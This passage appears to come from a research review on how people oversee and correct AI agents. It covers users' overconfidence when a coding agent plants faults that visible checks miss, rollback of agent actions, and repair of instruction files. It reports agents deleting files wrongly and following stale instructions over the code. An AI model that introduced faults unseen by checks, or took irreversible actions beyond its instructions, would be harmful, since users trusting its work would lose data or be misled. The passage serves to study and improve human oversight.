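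People were also overconfident in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the visible checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. These numbers are small, and differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. Still, a user whose agent has worked properly for weeks is much more like the second group.

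One solution is for software to point the user to the few decisions worth checking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, organised the record of an agent's run into a graph that links each activity to its evidence, then had a model pick out important decisions the user hadn't made. They tested this partly on 100 real coding sessions, using users' later feedback to determine what the model should have found. The graph improved results for most of the eight models tested. The evidence that it helps people is much weaker because it comes from five example cases.

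### Undoing what the agent did

Zhang and colleagues' tools changed the rules for next time but did not reverse what had already happened. That hardly matters for a light, which the owner can switch off. For an agent that has deleted files, undoing the damage may be more urgent than repairing the instruction.

Most failures in coding sessions need little repair. In Tang and colleagues' collection of 16,118 episodes, 90.5% led only to lost effort or trust for the developer, and another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in five of those it had spread to outside systems. These figures are approximate, because the model that rated severity matched human experts only 64% of the time. Other users may also find damage harder to reverse, since programmers commonly keep earlier versions of their files, while a folder such as Downloads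 usually has none.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the person or agent restoring it must already have permission to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Removing a row from a private spreadsheet can meet all three, but recalling an email can't because the recipient may have read it.

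In draft ratings of 203 agent tools that change something, they placed 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with help from an AI, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, and most of the others came out higher. The count doesn't show how often agents use each tool. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 0.3% of actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

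Restoring too much of a backup can erase good work along with the mistake. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and another person edited it afterwards. Restoring a copy from before both edits removed the agent's mistake and the other person's work. Comparing the original, the agent's version and the current file worked better, because it kept later edits to other paragraphs and stopped for a decision when two edits overlapped. A user who restores last Friday's payments sheet to remove one bad row will likewise lose every row added since. Undoing the single action is safer, but the log must contain enough detail to reverse it.

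The agent's own context may need undoing too. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later part, while changes to the outside world may be permanent. If the user restores a deleted folder but the agent's notes still list it as gone, the agent may act as if the folder were still missing. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the context and the environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so the agent can try something else.

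Such systems are rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. For the disk instruction, a user can already get most of the benefit by having the agent move files to the trash instead of deleting them, as long as nobody empties the trash before the user has checked it.

### Correcting a standing instruction

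Users mostly repair an agent's behaviour by sending it another message. Among the episodes whose ending Tang and colleagues could see, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% and without prompting in 3%. But only 9.3% of all episodes had a visible ending, so many problems may have gone unresolved or been fixed outside the conversation.

A correction made in conversation may not carry over to the next session. When a session had a failure, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the session had none. Part of this difference is probably because some projects are harder than others, but it is still a reason to put corrections that need to last in the instruction file.

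In a survey of 99 practitioners cited in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), 78% had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) classed 48.2% of changes to instruction files for GitHub's Copilot as reactive. Anthropic recommends updating the instruction file when its model Claude makes the same mistake a second time, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026).

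The participants who added a second rule to keep the blind closed tried much the same thing, and it didn't work. Adding a prohibition is more reasonable with agents, which can weigh it against the older instruction, but the user can't easily tell whether it made any difference.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this by replaying five past failures from a personal project, with and without their fixes, three times each. The agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, the failure didn't happen even without the fix, so anyone who had just added the fix would have wrongly credited it. The fourth failure returned without its fix. That fix was an automatic check, not a written rule, and it prevented the failure every time.

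As with dry runs, a few faultless repeats prove little, because an agent's runs vary. An agent that makes a mistake in 20% of runs has about a 51% chance of making none in three. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests using this variation by comparing successful and failed runs step by step to find where they diverge.

A study that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites found that instruction files more than tripled in length over their lifetimes, and that older instructions were less likely to be deleted. It is unclear how much harm the length does. Another cited study, an experiment with 1,650 sessions, found that neither file length nor contradictions within the file significantly affected how well agents followed instructions.

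Outdated instructions are a clearer problem. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents on 40 projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. The agents usually followed the file. After the researchers added a sentence giving the existing code precedence, the agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices. A home user could write a similar sentence, such as "If these notes don't match how my folders are organised now, go by the folders and tell me." Nobody seems to have tested such a sentence outside programming.

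### Repairing an instruction from examples

Marking mistakes could work for agents too, especially when they act on files. Suppose that the last three clear-outs removed 40 files, and the user marks four invoices as mistakes. Software could propose several changes to the disk instruction and score them with Zhang and colleagues' formula:

| Proposed change | Marked files it would have kept (*O*) | Other files it would also have kept (*C*) | Score |
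|---|---|---|---|
| Keep anything saved from an email | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep all PDFs | 4 | 15 | −11 |
| Stop clearing out Downloads | 4 | 36 | −32 |

The first change ranks highest because it saves the invoices and still clears out nearly everything else. However, the formula's weights would need adjusting, because the penalty for an extra action is only a quarter of a point, which is sensible for a light but far too lenient for a deletion.

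Inferring mistakes from corrections might work better here than it did in the smart home. When a user restores a file from the trash, even weeks later, the software can identify which deletion was wrong. This method would still miss a backup that never ran, because the user has nothing to undo.

The user also has to choose the right change, and Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly ignored the preview. *Visualizing Differences to Improve End-User Understanding of Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a display that may suit such users better. The display shows only the situations where the proposed sets of rules would behave differently, and the user picks the outcome they want. Comparing the text of the rules can be misleading because sets that look different can have the same effect, as a set of seven rules and a set of four did in the paper's example. The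 researchers had tried their designs only in informal pilot studies.

For the disk instruction, the software might show the user a PDF manual from a manufacturer's website and let them choose whether to keep it. If they choose to delete it, the software can rule out "keep all PDFs" without the user reading either version of the instruction. It can then test the approved change on the old list of files and save the four invoices and the manual as test cases, as Botender does.
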